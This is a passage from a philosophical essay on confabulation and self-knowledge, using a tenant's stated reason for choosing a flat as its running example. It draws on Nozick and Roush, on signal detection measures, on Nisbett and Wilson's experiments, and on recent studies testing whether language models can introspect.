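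Philosophers of perception have argued about a very similar case. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, asks what seeing requires beyond having an experience that matches the scene and is caused by it. In one of his examples, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that produce the experience of one particular landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance, he is facing just such a landscape. He doesn't see it, because he would have had the same experience in front of any other bright scene. Lewis proposes that seeing requires that, over a large class of alternative scenes, different scenes would have caused different experiences, each matching its scene.

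Lewis then describes a case in which my eyes are working normally and the scene before me causes a matching experience in the usual way, but a censor is standing by to give me exactly this experience whatever the scene may be. The censor does nothing, because the scene is already producing the experience. Lewis admits that the case is hard, but concludes that I don't see, because I have no capacity to tell one scene from another. We might object that my experience would have been different if the scene had changed and the censor had stayed idle. Lewis replies that the censor *wouldn't* have stayed idle, and that we don't generally hold fixed the fact that nothing intervened.

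Two years later, Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, called this a clear case of seeing. Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat, as Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* explains, so Lewis was answering himself. The reply looks at a stage partway between the scene and the experience, such as a signal on its way to the brain, after the censor has checked the scene but before the point where it would step in:

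1. If the scene had been different, the signal would have been different.
2. If the signal had been different, the experience would have been different.

In the second step we change only the signal. The scene is still the actual one, so the censor has already found nothing to correct and stays idle. The experience therefore depends on the scene step by step, though not overall. (Counterfactuals aren't always transitive, as the example of Hoover the Russian communist shows.) Le Catt counts this stepwise dependence as enough for seeing.

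The tenant's habit of supplying a plausible reason plays the role of the censor. If the price hadn't been her reason, her memory would have offered something different, or nothing. If she had been about to give a different answer, and the habit had stayed idle as it actually did, she would have given that answer. So her report depends on her reason step by step, and we can call it genuine even though it is insensitive. I find this more convincing than Lewis's original verdict, at least for self-reports, because confabulating is something a person does and the tenant hasn't done it.

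Le Catt adds the qualification that the censor has to be separate from the mechanism that produces the experience. If it is built in, there is no clear verdict. Human memory may well be like this. Bernecker quotes the psychologist Engel, who says we put a memory together from pieces when we need it. If the process that retrieves the tenant's reason also fills gaps with likely reasons, she has no separate backup for us to set aside, and there may be no fact about whether she remembered or confabulated.

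### A backup that hides the damage

Roche's *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection* gives a reason to think that most of us have such a backup. According to the inner sense theory, people detect their own mental states in a special, perception-like way. But people can also interpret themselves as they interpret others, by working out which mental states would make sense of their behavior. Roche thinks that confabulations come from this self-interpretation.

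In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley that Roche describes, a participant and an accomplice of the experimenters moved a cursor together over a screen of pictured objects. The participant wore headphones and heard words, some of which named an object on the screen. On some trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the named object. Participants tended to say they had intended to stop there, and they claimed more intention when the gap between the word and the stop was shorter. When the word came a second after the stop, they claimed none. Their answers followed the evidence that an onlooker who knew what they were thinking about would have used.

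Roche argues that if someone's inner sense were damaged, they could still say what they want or intend, because interpretation would take over, and hardly anyone would notice. Interpretation usually gives the right answer, since people mostly act for the reasons that make most sense of their actions. When it goes wrong, others tend to defer to what a person says about their own mind. Some false claims even become true, as when I wrongly say that I intend to go to a party and then form the intention because I said so.

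The damaged person might not notice either. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, an experimenter can show an instruction to the right half without it reaching the left half, which controls speech. A patient told this way to leave the room might get up and explain that he wanted a drink. Experimenters sometimes reminded another patient, Joe, that the operation made such mistakes likely. He agreed, then made them again in the next series of trials. Roche concludes that interpreting oneself needn't feel any different from knowing directly.

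A single counterfactual may not separate a tenant with a working inner sense from one who relies entirely on interpretation. If there had been no reason to find, both might have said "the price". A pattern of counterfactuals, of the kind Lewis asks for, separates them better. If her reason had been the light, the garden or the walk to work, the tenant with a working inner sense would have named it, provided she remembered it, while the other would have named whichever reason looked most plausible. Their answers differ only when the true reason isn't the most plausible one. Roche notes that confabulation experiments work by creating this mismatch, which is also why their results may be weak evidence of how often self-interpretation goes wrong in everyday life.

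### Right because of the coffee

A report can also pass the test without coming from the state it describes. Suppose a man drinks three strong coffees before an interview and becomes tense. When a friend asks how he is, he says "tense" and believes he is reporting a feeling. But he is too busy rehearsing his answers to pay attention to how he feels, and he says it only because he knows he has drunk the coffee. Coffee always makes him tense, and nothing else that morning would have. If he hadn't been tense, it would have been because he hadn't drunk the coffee, and then he wouldn't have believed he was tense. His belief is therefore sensitive, even though his tension did nothing to produce it.

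Lewis also has a case like this. A man hallucinates at random in front of a screen, while a fast computer monitors his brain, predicts each hallucination, and lights up the screen to match. In a sense, his experience would match whatever was on the screen, but he doesn't see the screen, because his earlier brain states cause both the picture and the experience. Lewis excludes backtracking, so we change what is on the screen without changing the man's earlier brain states, and the match disappears. Similarly, if we keep the three coffees and somehow remove the tension, the man before the interview still says that he is tense.

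Excluding backtracking gives the right verdict on whether the man's report is genuine, but Nozick can't exclude it from his account of knowledge, because we often know about one effect through its cause, as Barrington's example of lightning and thunder showed. The man before the interview may well know that he is tense, just as his wife could know it by counting the cups, but he has no way of knowing this that isn't also open to her. So a person can confabulate about something they know, if confabulations don't have to be false or unjustified.

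A ban on backtracking doesn't settle every case. In an example from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, Kent is in a car accident, and a second accident wipes out his memory of it. A hypnotist then gives him the belief that he was in an accident, and by coincidence the details match the first one. Kent's belief is true, but he doesn't remember the accident. Bernecker then considers a hypnotist who wouldn't have planted the belief unless it was true. In that case Kent's belief depends causally on the accident, through the hypnotist. Bernecker is inclined to call this remembering, as long as a wide range of accidents would have led to correspondingly different beliefs. To me it sounds more like being told. If so, it matters how the dependence comes about as well as whether it exists.

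### Does it help to hold the method fixed?

If we hold the method fixed, as with the grandmother, the report of the tenant with the backup becomes sensitive, provided that remembering counts as a separate method. The verdict on the coffee drinker doesn't change. He judges by how much coffee he has had, and if he had drunk none, he would have concluded correctly by the same method that he wasn't tense. We could describe his method as "going by these three coffees", so that he has drunk them in every world we consider, but descriptions that narrow caused problems in the grandmother case.

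Another objection is that the test is circular. We set aside the tenant's made-up answer because we have classified making something up as a different method from remembering. But we wanted to use the test to find out which of the two she was doing. Lewis raises a similar complaint against the idea that seeing requires the "standard" causal process. If a few people turned out to have visual systems that work on quite different principles, we would probably stretch "standard" to include them, but only because we already thought that they could see.

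Peter Carruthers holds that we know our own beliefs and intentions only by interpreting ourselves. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he says that many of his opponents now accept that people sometimes introspect and sometimes interpret, and he argues that they need a principled account of when people do which. Without one, they could call every correct report introspection and every mistake interpretation, whatever the evidence.

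The charge is damaging if sensitivity is meant as a test for telling, from a report alone, whether someone is confabulating. It does less damage to sensitivity as part of a definition. We could in principle identify a process by how it works, before deciding whether to call it introspection, and then ask what it would have produced if the person's reason had been different. Stepwise dependence doesn't require us to name a method, since it only requires *some* suitable intermediate stage. We would still need to know whether the backup was a separate process, but that is a question about how the person's mind works.

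Nozick can't reply this way without giving up his "from the inside" rule, which treats remembering a reason and inventing one as the same method if they feel alike. So it matters for him whether people can tell the two apart.

### Can people tell when they are confabulating?

Robin Scaife argued in 2014 that they can't, and that this threatens self-knowledge:

1. People sometimes give inaccurate accounts of how they made a decision.
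2. They can't reliably distinguish these from accurate accounts from the first-person perspective.
3. So if we have only first-person evidence, we can never be certain that our self-knowledge is accurate.

This resembles the brain-in-a-vat argument, except that there is plenty of evidence that people confabulate and none that anyone is a brain in a vat.

The conclusion is only about certainty, and most epistemologists think we can know things without being certain of them. To show that the tenant doesn't *know* her reason, Scaife would need a further premise, which a sensitivity condition might supply. If claim 2 is right, her belief that she isn't confabulating is insensitive, since she would hold it even if she were confabulating. But Nozick, who gave up closure, could say that she knows the price was her reason without knowing that she isn't confabulating. This reply works only if she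 wouldn't have confabulated had the price not been her reason. That is much less certain than the corresponding claim about the vat, since giving a stock answer about a flat isn't a remote possibility.

In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, a reply to Carruthers, Fiala and Nichols (2009) deny that confabulating feels the same as introspecting. Their point bears directly on claim 2. When people report what they are thinking now, they are quick and sure. When they confabulate, they often hesitate. In one study, a participant who was asked why they had accepted more electric shocks than average began, "Gee, I don't really know". Wheatley told Fiala and Nichols that people who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion typically say "I don't know" before they come up with a reason. Fiala and Nichols also describe footage of a split-brain patient called Joe, whose right hemisphere sees a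 saw while his left sees a hammer. He draws a saw with his left hand, and when the experimenter asks why, he says "I dunno".

Fiala and Nichols admit that these are anecdotes and that the question needs controlled studies. Some of the anecdotes also don't show that confabulators are less confident. "I dunno" isn't a confabulation, and someone may hesitate because the question is strange. (On Hirstein's definition, a person who isn't confident isn't confabulating, so we can't use that definition to ask whether confabulators are less confident.) Scaife cites experiments in which people explained choices that they hadn't made. The researchers compared their response times, pauses and laughter with those of people explaining real choices, and found no sign that they were less sure. Even if confabulators are less confident on average, that may not be enough for the tenant to tell whether she has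 just confabulated.

Others question how much the experiments show about self-knowledge in general. Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons*, argues that psychologists often confuse the considerations people act on with other influences on them. Some of the shoppers may have been like Bortolotti's Sylvia, right about their reason and ignorant only of why the stockings looked brightest to them. If so, they aren't examples of claim 1. This may well mean that fewer of the cases in the literature are confabulations, but some still are, since the argument doesn't apply to the patient who got up to get a drink.

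Andreotta (2020), in *Confabulation and Introspection*, replies to Carruthers, who claims that the patterns in our mistakes about ourselves show that we are interpreting ourselves. Andreotta accepts that people make these mistakes but argues that the patterns aren't in the data. If that is right, confabulation gives us little reason to think that *all* self-knowledge is interpretation. The argument doesn't answer Scaife, though, because claims 1 and 2 don't mention any pattern.

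Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, describes a different pattern and thinks it counts against the interpretive view. People seem readier to invent good reasons for their own attitudes than for anyone else's. In one study, people took a test in pairs, and the experimenters told one member of each pair that they had scored above average and the other that they had scored below. Those told they had scored above average thought better of the test. When the experimenters explained this self-protective bias, participants were more likely to see it in the other person's opinion than in their own. In a similar study, showing people what the other person had been thinking barely reduced this difference. If we interpreted ourselves just as we interpret others, only with more evidence, giving people more of that evidence about others should have narrowed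 the gap.

Keeling argues that we feel an obligation to know the reasons for our attitudes, and confabulate because we want to have met it. This would explain why people make up reasons even when they believe that nobody will read them. Keeling takes this explanation to support the view that we have distinctive access to our reasons. But people can want to have met an obligation that they are unable to meet. Keeling also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others.

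Another reply concedes much more to Scaife. Victoria McGeer and others hold that a person's authority about her own mind depends partly on self-regulation, which means making what she does match what she says about herself, or the reverse. Suppose the tenant confabulated her report. Having said that she goes by price, she may start to do so, and turn down an expensive flat the following year. This can't make it true that she chose on price in March, but it makes her a better guide to what she will do next. Or a friend may point out that she took the most expensive of the six flats she saw, and she may withdraw what she said. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome typically do neither, and often seem indifferent to the problem.

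This defends authority more than knowledge, and the two kinds of self-regulation affect sensitivity differently. A tenant who lives up to her stock answer makes it true, and eventually safe, but like the man with his porridge, she would still give it no matter what had moved her. Only a tenant who is willing to withdraw her answer comes closer to meeting condition 3, and she often needs other people's help to do so. Kathleen Murphy-Hollies argues that we need input from others to understand our own reasons, and that we should aim to confabulate well rather than never. But the friend can help only if there is something for her to notice, and there may be nothing if the flat was both cheap and full of light.

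## How can a counterfactual condition be measured?

An experimenter can arrange for something to reveal a mistake, whereas the tenant's friend can correct her only if something about the flat reveals it. We can't rerun one afternoon in March with a different reason behind the choice, but we can collect many choices, some driven by price and some not, ask for the reason each time, and count how often people say "price" when price wasn't the reason. This method uses what people say as a measure of what they believe, so anyone who is only offering a good justification will distort the count.

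### From closest worlds to probabilities

Roush rewrote Nozick's conditions in a form that suits counting. Leaving aside knowledge by inference, a person's true belief that *p* is knowledge if two probabilities are high (the bar means "given that"):

1. P(¬B*p* | ¬*p*), the probability that she doesn't believe *p* given that *p* is false. This replaces sensitivity.
2. P(B*p* | *p*), the probability that she believes *p* given that *p* is true. This replaces adherence.

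How high they must be depends on how bad the person judging the case thinks each kind of error would be.

Roush prefers probabilities because the worlds most similar to ours aren't always the ones that matter. Suppose you are looking at a tree. The laws of physics allow a minute probability that a tiny cosmic ray vaporises the tree, stops where it stood and looks just like a tree from where you are. Physically, that world is more like ours than one in which landscapers cut the tree down and haul it away. The ray would fool you, but it seems too improbable to stop you from knowing that there is a tree. A conditional probability weights each way for *p* to be false by how likely it is, so the landscapers count for far more than the ray.

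We still have to decide what to hold fixed. Roughly, Roush lets something vary if *p*'s being false would affect it more than it affects whether *p* is false. So the tenant's memory varies with her reason, while the rent and her bank balance stay fixed.

*Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* shows that conditional probabilities also have a problem. If a quantity can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that it is exactly zero is usually zero. Roush's first probability is then undefined for the belief that the quantity isn't exactly zero, even though we can know this just by looking at the measurement. Other theories that use probability have the same problem, and there are ways to fix it. Experimenters face a more practical version. If a tenant has always chosen flats on price, there are no choices made on other grounds to count, so the experimenter has to create them.

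### Two reporters

Suppose price drives 90% of choices. Reporter A says "price" in 80% of the price-driven cases and in 10% of the others. Reporter B always says "price", like the tenant with the stock answer. Over 1,000 choices, we would expect:

| | Price was the reason (900) | Something else was (100) |
|---|---|---|
| A says "price" | 720 | 10 |
| A says something else | 180 | 90 |
| B says "price" | 900 | 100 |
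| B says something else | 0 | 0 |

In 81% of cases, A is right about whether price was the reason, and B is right in 90%. B is more accurate even though B's answer never depends on the reason. Language models can be accurate in the same way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture.

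The hit rate is how often someone reports a state when it is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report it when it is absent. A has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while both of B's rates are 100%. Roush's first probability, which measures Nozick's sensitivity, is one minus the false-alarm rate. The second, which measures adherence, is the hit rate. So A scores 90% on sensitivity and 80% on adherence, while B scores 0% on sensitivity and 100% on adherence.

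Doctors and statisticians use "sensitivity" to mean a test's hit rate, which corresponds to Nozick's *adherence*. Nozick's sensitivity corresponds to a test's *specificity*, which is how often the test comes out negative when the condition is absent. In *Dimensional Reliabilism*, Palermos (2023) avoids this ambiguity by calling the hit rate "recall", and distinguishes it from precision, the share of positive results that are true.

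A's precision is 720 out of 730, so each "price" report from A has a 98.6% chance of being true, compared with 90% for B. We can also get these figures from the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Before either report, the odds that price was the reason are 9 to 1. A's likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 72 to 1 when A says "price". B's ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 when B says it.

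When A names some other reason, price was still the real one in 180 of 270 cases. If we only want to guess whether price was the reason, we should guess that it was, whatever A says. A's reports still change how sure we should be, so how useful they are depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush makes this point with an example of two factory inspectors, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. One widget in a thousand is defective. Smith approves every widget, and so misjudges one in a thousand. Jones uses a detector that misjudges three in a thousand good widgets and three in a thousand defective ones. Out of a million widgets, Smith lets all 1,000 defective ones through. Jones lets through about 3, but throws away nearly 3,000 good ones. Smith's method may be better if the factory makes tin openers, but we would want Jones's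 if it makes masks for hospital staff.

Smith's record also depends on how many of the widgets are defective. If half of a batch is defective, Smith gets half of it wrong, while Jones's error rate stays about the same. Similarly, if price drove only half of all choices, A would be right 85% of the time and B only 50%.

### Telling reasons apart, and being ready to say "price"

A makes more mistakes than B partly because A is reluctant to say "price". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint light, gives separate measures of how well someone can distinguish two situations and how readily they say yes.

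Imagine that each time we ask, A has some amount of evidence that price was the reason, and says "price" if it exceeds a threshold. Over many choices, the amounts form one bell curve for the price-driven cases and another, lower down, for the rest. If the curves have the same width, the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formula, with *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

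d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. B's two rates are equal, so B's d′ is 0. (Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity" too, which is a third use of the word.)

Suppose A had the same evidence but a lower threshold, and so said "price" in 95% of the price-driven cases. The false-alarm rate would rise to about 32%. A would be right about 92% of the time, more often than B, and d′ would still be 2.1. But A would do worse on Nozick's condition, because A would say "price" in nearly a third of the cases where price wasn't the reason. d′ measures how well someone can tell reasons apart, but we need the false-alarm rate to judge whether their "price" reports are sensitive.

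### Setting the reason instead of observing it

We could try to measure these rates by finding tenants who chose on price and tenants who didn't. But being short of money can both make people choose on price and lead them to assume that they did. Like the coffee drinker who says he is tense, tenants could then have a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate without the reason affecting their reports.

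To prevent this, the experimenter has to set the reason, preferably at random, without changing the bank balance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents grounding as a test of this kind: for the internal property that a report describes, "changing that property would change the report".

Random assignment also brings us closer to measuring Nozick's condition 3. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the probability that one event wouldn't have happened without another, given that both happened. If the first event is A saying "price" and the second is price being the reason, this is the probability that a true report by A meets condition 3.

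We can't measure this directly, because we never see the same choice both with and without its actual reason. But we can put a limit on it:

1. In 100 price-driven choices, A says "price" about 80 times.
2. If we had given A some other reason for those same 100 choices, A would have said "price" about 10 times.
3. So at most 10 of the 80 true reports would have occurred anyway, and at least 70 of them, or seven in eight, depended on the reason.

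In general, the proportion is at least 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For B, *R* is 1 and there is no such guarantee. (In fact, none of B's true reports depended on the reason, since B would have said "price" every time.)

The second step relies on random assignment. Suppose we had only watched people choose, and the people who chose on price would have said "price" no matter what. Then we couldn't use the other group's 10% to estimate what the price group would have said otherwise, and far more than 10 of the 80 reports might have occurred anyway.

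Asking the question can also change the answer. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined language models' numerical ratings of emotion-like internal states. Altering a state changed the rating as expected. But asking for a rating disturbed the state, and the rating mostly reflected the state after the question, not before it. So a report can respond to an intervention and still be a poor measure of the state before the question. The tenant's friend may run into the same problem if being asked why she took the flat makes the tenant settle on the price as her reason.

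### Would an outsider do as well?

A report can depend on a state through evidence that anyone could use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused his answer, and if he hadn't had one, he would have said so. But he isn't introspecting, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

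To test for privileged access, we therefore need to compare the reporter with an outsider who has the same public evidence. Song and colleagues did this with a language model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. They had a model write a sentence and judge whether its temperature was high or low, then gave the prompt and the sentence to another model and asked it to make the same judgment. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than the outside models were, and neither group did better than chance. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always judged their temperature to be high, whatever the setting.

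This test is too easy if the outsider has too little information. *Looking Inward* (2024) used a stronger outsider, a second model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour, and the first model still predicted its own behaviour better. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, recommends comparing a model with the best of three outsiders: another copy of itself, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible outputs. The experiments used only another copy, but no model's reports beat even that, so a stronger outsider wouldn't have changed the result.

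The tenant may know her reason even if her friend can name it just as well. She may know it the same way her friend does, by noticing how long she spent in the kitchen. Comparing their answers only tests whether she has a way of knowing that her friend lacks.

### Separating causes that go together

Suppose that in our experiment every flat chosen on price was cheap and every other flat was expensive. Then "price was my reason" and "this flat is cheap" are true in exactly the same cases, so someone who only looks at the rent gets a perfect score. The experiment lacks the informative cases, which are cheap flats that people chose for some other reason.

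In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same gap in experiments on concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's activation pattern to a model's internal state and ask whether the model notices. If every trial either has an injection or is normal, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate the two, Singh et al. added a third kind of trial with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, which could make its state unusual. Two models that had done better than chance at telling injections from normal trials often reported an injection on these trials too, which suggests that they may have been detecting an unusual state rather than the injection itself.

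Ferrara adds another control for concept-injection experiments, a random change to the activations that disrupts the model's output about as much as the injection does. If the model reports both equally often, it may only be detecting that something has gone wrong.

Controls like these can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Singh and colleagues also argue that a perfect score wouldn't show that a model was monitoring itself. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could detect injections reliably. Its reports would be grounded and could be as sensitive as we like, but many people would hesitate to call them self-knowledge.

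### What confidence ratings measure

Instead, psychologists more often measure whether people know when they are right. Typically, a participant makes a long series of simple judgements, such as which of two patterns is brighter, and rates their confidence in each. People with good insight are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy is simple to calculate, but Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that factors such as a general preference for one response can distort it. A common alternative is meta-d′, the d′ that someone with perfect insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a participant's judgements give a d′ of 2, but their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal rater whose d′ is 1.5. Then meta-d′ is 1.5, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is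 0.75. The participant has lost some of the evidence behind their judgements by the time they rate their confidence.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested meta-d′ and 16 other measures. To check that they worked, Rahnev altered a few of the confidence ratings, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones. Altering 2% of the ratings reduced the average meta-d′ in one dataset from 1.14 to 0.98. All 17 measures fell, as they should. But many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most agreed poorly when the same people were retested, so they may be a weak basis for calling one person more self-aware than another.

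Even a perfect measure of this kind would leave out most of what we want to know about the tenant. It compares people's confidence in their judgements with the correctness of those judgements, which are usually about the world. A participant could score well by noticing that some of the patterns were blurry, which an onlooker could also notice. The measure also doesn't show whether a person's report would have changed if their reason had been different.

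We could ask A to rate how confident A is in each report about a reason. If A were no more confident in the accurate reports than in the inaccurate ones, that would support Scaife's claim that people can't tell the two apart. But to score the ratings, we would have to know what drove each choice, so we would still have to set the reasons ourselves.

Confidence can carry information that a person's or a model's answers don't. Ferrara found that one model gave the same answer every time when asked whether its computation had changed, so its answers were as uninformative as B's. But it was less confident when its computation had changed. Given one altered trial and one unaltered trial, we could pick out the altered one from the model's confidence about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

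### From many reports to one

Suppose A says "price" about a particular flat. If the case is typical, the report is 98.6% likely to be true, and if it is true, there is at least a seven in eight chance that it depended on the reason. We can't tell from the rates whether this report is one of the exceptions, or how A arrived at it. A might have a slightly unreliable memory that works the same way every time. Or A might remember perfectly 70% of the time and otherwise make something up, happening to say "price" in a third of those cases. That also gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In the second case, A presumably knows the reason on most occasions and confabulates on the rest.

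The seven-in-eight figure also leaves out genuine reports from people with an unused backup, such as the tenant who remembers her reason but would otherwise have given the stock answer.

B's reports are 90% likely to be true, but Roush explains why relying on a figure like that is a mistake. Suppose 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and nobody can tell which one didn't. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but a court that convicted on that basis would also convict the innocent man if he came to trial, because the evidence against him is the same as against everyone else. Similarly, B's false reports look exactly like the true ones.

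The measured false-alarm rate also depends on which cases we test. Suppose the rent was high in five out of six of the choices that price didn't drive. A says "price" in 2% of these high-rent cases and 50% of the low-rent ones, so the average is still 10%. But an experimenter who tested only expensive flats would correctly report a rate of 2%, and one who tested only cheap flats would correctly report 50%.

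The choice of test cases therefore determines which alternatives count, as "closest worlds" did for Nozick. The experimenter decides how much weight to give each way of not choosing on price, and that weight needn't match how similar the alternative is to the actual case or how likely it is. If A's report is about a cheap flat, the closest alternative is one where the flat is just as cheap but A chose it for some other reason. Roush's rule also requires holding the rent fixed. The relevant false-alarm rate is then 50%. If A's hit rate for cheap flats is still 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 instead of 8.

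## Do people know the causes of their own choices?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiments in which researchers control the causes of people's responses and then ask about them. In most of these, Nisbett and Wilson changed one feature of a situation for some participants but not others, measured whether it made a difference, and asked participants whether it had influenced them. Participants were bad at judging whether it had.

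### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

The stocking study came about by accident, while Nisbett and Wilson were trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of some clothes. They asked 52 passers-by which of the four identical pairs was the best quality, and people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. (A study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a bias to the right.) Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer", so the hit rate for position was close to zero.

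In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, learning the related pairs doubled how often students gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third of the students said they probably had. But for some target words no students reported an influence, and for others the number who did was much larger than the number the pairs had probably affected.

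People also reported influences that had made no difference, as the table shows.

| What the experimenters varied | What difference it made | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a teacher with a foreign accent was warm or cold in a filmed interview | Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive; most who saw the cold version found them irritating | Liking or disliking him hadn't affected these ratings; those who saw the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less |
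| A power saw running outside during a film | None | 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film |
| A badly focused projector | None | 27% said it had lowered at least one rating |
| A passage about a messy crib, in a story where a baby drowns | None | 86% of those who read it said it had increased the story's emotional impact |
| A promise that electric shocks would do "no permanent damage" | None on how much shock people predicted they would take | Most said it had affected their prediction |

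Even a correct report may not show that someone has noticed what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment from 1931 in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier had shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

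Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it. But they were looking for influences that people would miss, so we can infer little from the results about how often people are wrong in everyday life.

### What outsiders guessed

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. If so, an outsider who knows what people generally like about parties should be able to explain his enjoyment about as accurately as he can.

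Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five factors: whether the applicant was described as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participants expected to meet her. The participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each factor had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, read a one-line description of each factor and said how it would affect them.

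For intelligence, the participants' reports matched the actual effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The outsiders did just as well on intelligence (0.98) and about as badly on the rest. The two groups' answers correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99, so they agreed even where both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that accurate reports come from the same general theories as inaccurate ones. They proposed counting someone as aware of an influence only if she reports it more accurately than an outsider with a general description of the situation.

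Because the experimenters varied each factor at random, they could measure how much the ratings counterfactually depended on it and check the reports against that. Comparing the reports with outsiders' answers then showed whether an accurate report required private information. The reports about intelligence were accurate, but outsiders could match them. Those reports may also have been insensitive. A woman who says that the academic record raised her opinion of the applicant's intelligence is probably right. But if she says so because academic records generally have that effect, she would have said the same even if this one hadn't affected her.

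### Averages and individuals

In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that nothing could count against this theory, since both correct and incorrect reports fit it. That seems too strong, because reports that were clearly better than outsiders' guesses would count against it. Their statistical objection is more serious. Nisbett and Bellows had compared participants' *average* reports with the *average* effects, which doesn't show whether each woman knew what had influenced her. Smith and Miller compared each woman's reports with her own ratings. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they found small but significant correlations, with women who said that something had influenced them tending to give above-average ratings. This is some evidence of individual insight, but a woman could also have inferred the influence from her own high ratings.

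The detergent study has the same problem. Suppose 100 students learn "ocean–moon" and 20 of them say "Tide". About 10 would have said it anyway. So if one of the 20 says she thought of Tide because her mother uses it, she may well be right, and the experimenters can't tell. They can still draw a conclusion about the group, because if hardly any of the 20 mention the word pair, about half of them are missing something that influenced them.

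Critics also complained that each participant saw only one version of the situation. Someone who watches a film with a saw running outside has no quiet viewing to compare it with, and even the researchers needed two groups to find out whether the noise mattered. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that people see only one version in everyday life too. We meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never two who are identical except for their warmth. And if people did see several versions, they could work out what influenced them by watching their own behaviour. Critics who make this complaint also concede a good deal to Nisbett and Wilson, since people wouldn't need a comparison if they could directly observe what influenced them.

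*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that what participants thought the experimenters wanted could account for the results. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Davies (2017), in *Self-knowledge, Deliberation, and Memory*, points to a further assumption, that the shoppers should either have recognised the role of position or admitted they didn't know why they chose as they did. A shopper like Bortolotti's Sylvia did neither but was right about her reason.

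### Colleges and moods

Later experimenters scored people individually. In a 1980 experiment that MacCoun describes, Peter White had people rate 32 fictitious characters, which let him calculate how much each piece of information affected each person's ratings. People who reported the influences straight away were more accurate about some of them than people who waited a week. The difference disappeared when White averaged across participants, as Nisbett and Bellows had. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed the data and found no evidence that remembering the process had made reports more accurate. MacCoun also used 32 descriptions of people, and asked some participants to think aloud or pay careful attention to the task. Participants' reports were fairly accurate, but these instructions made no significant difference to accuracy.

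Two other studies that MacCoun describes reached opposite conclusions about outsiders:

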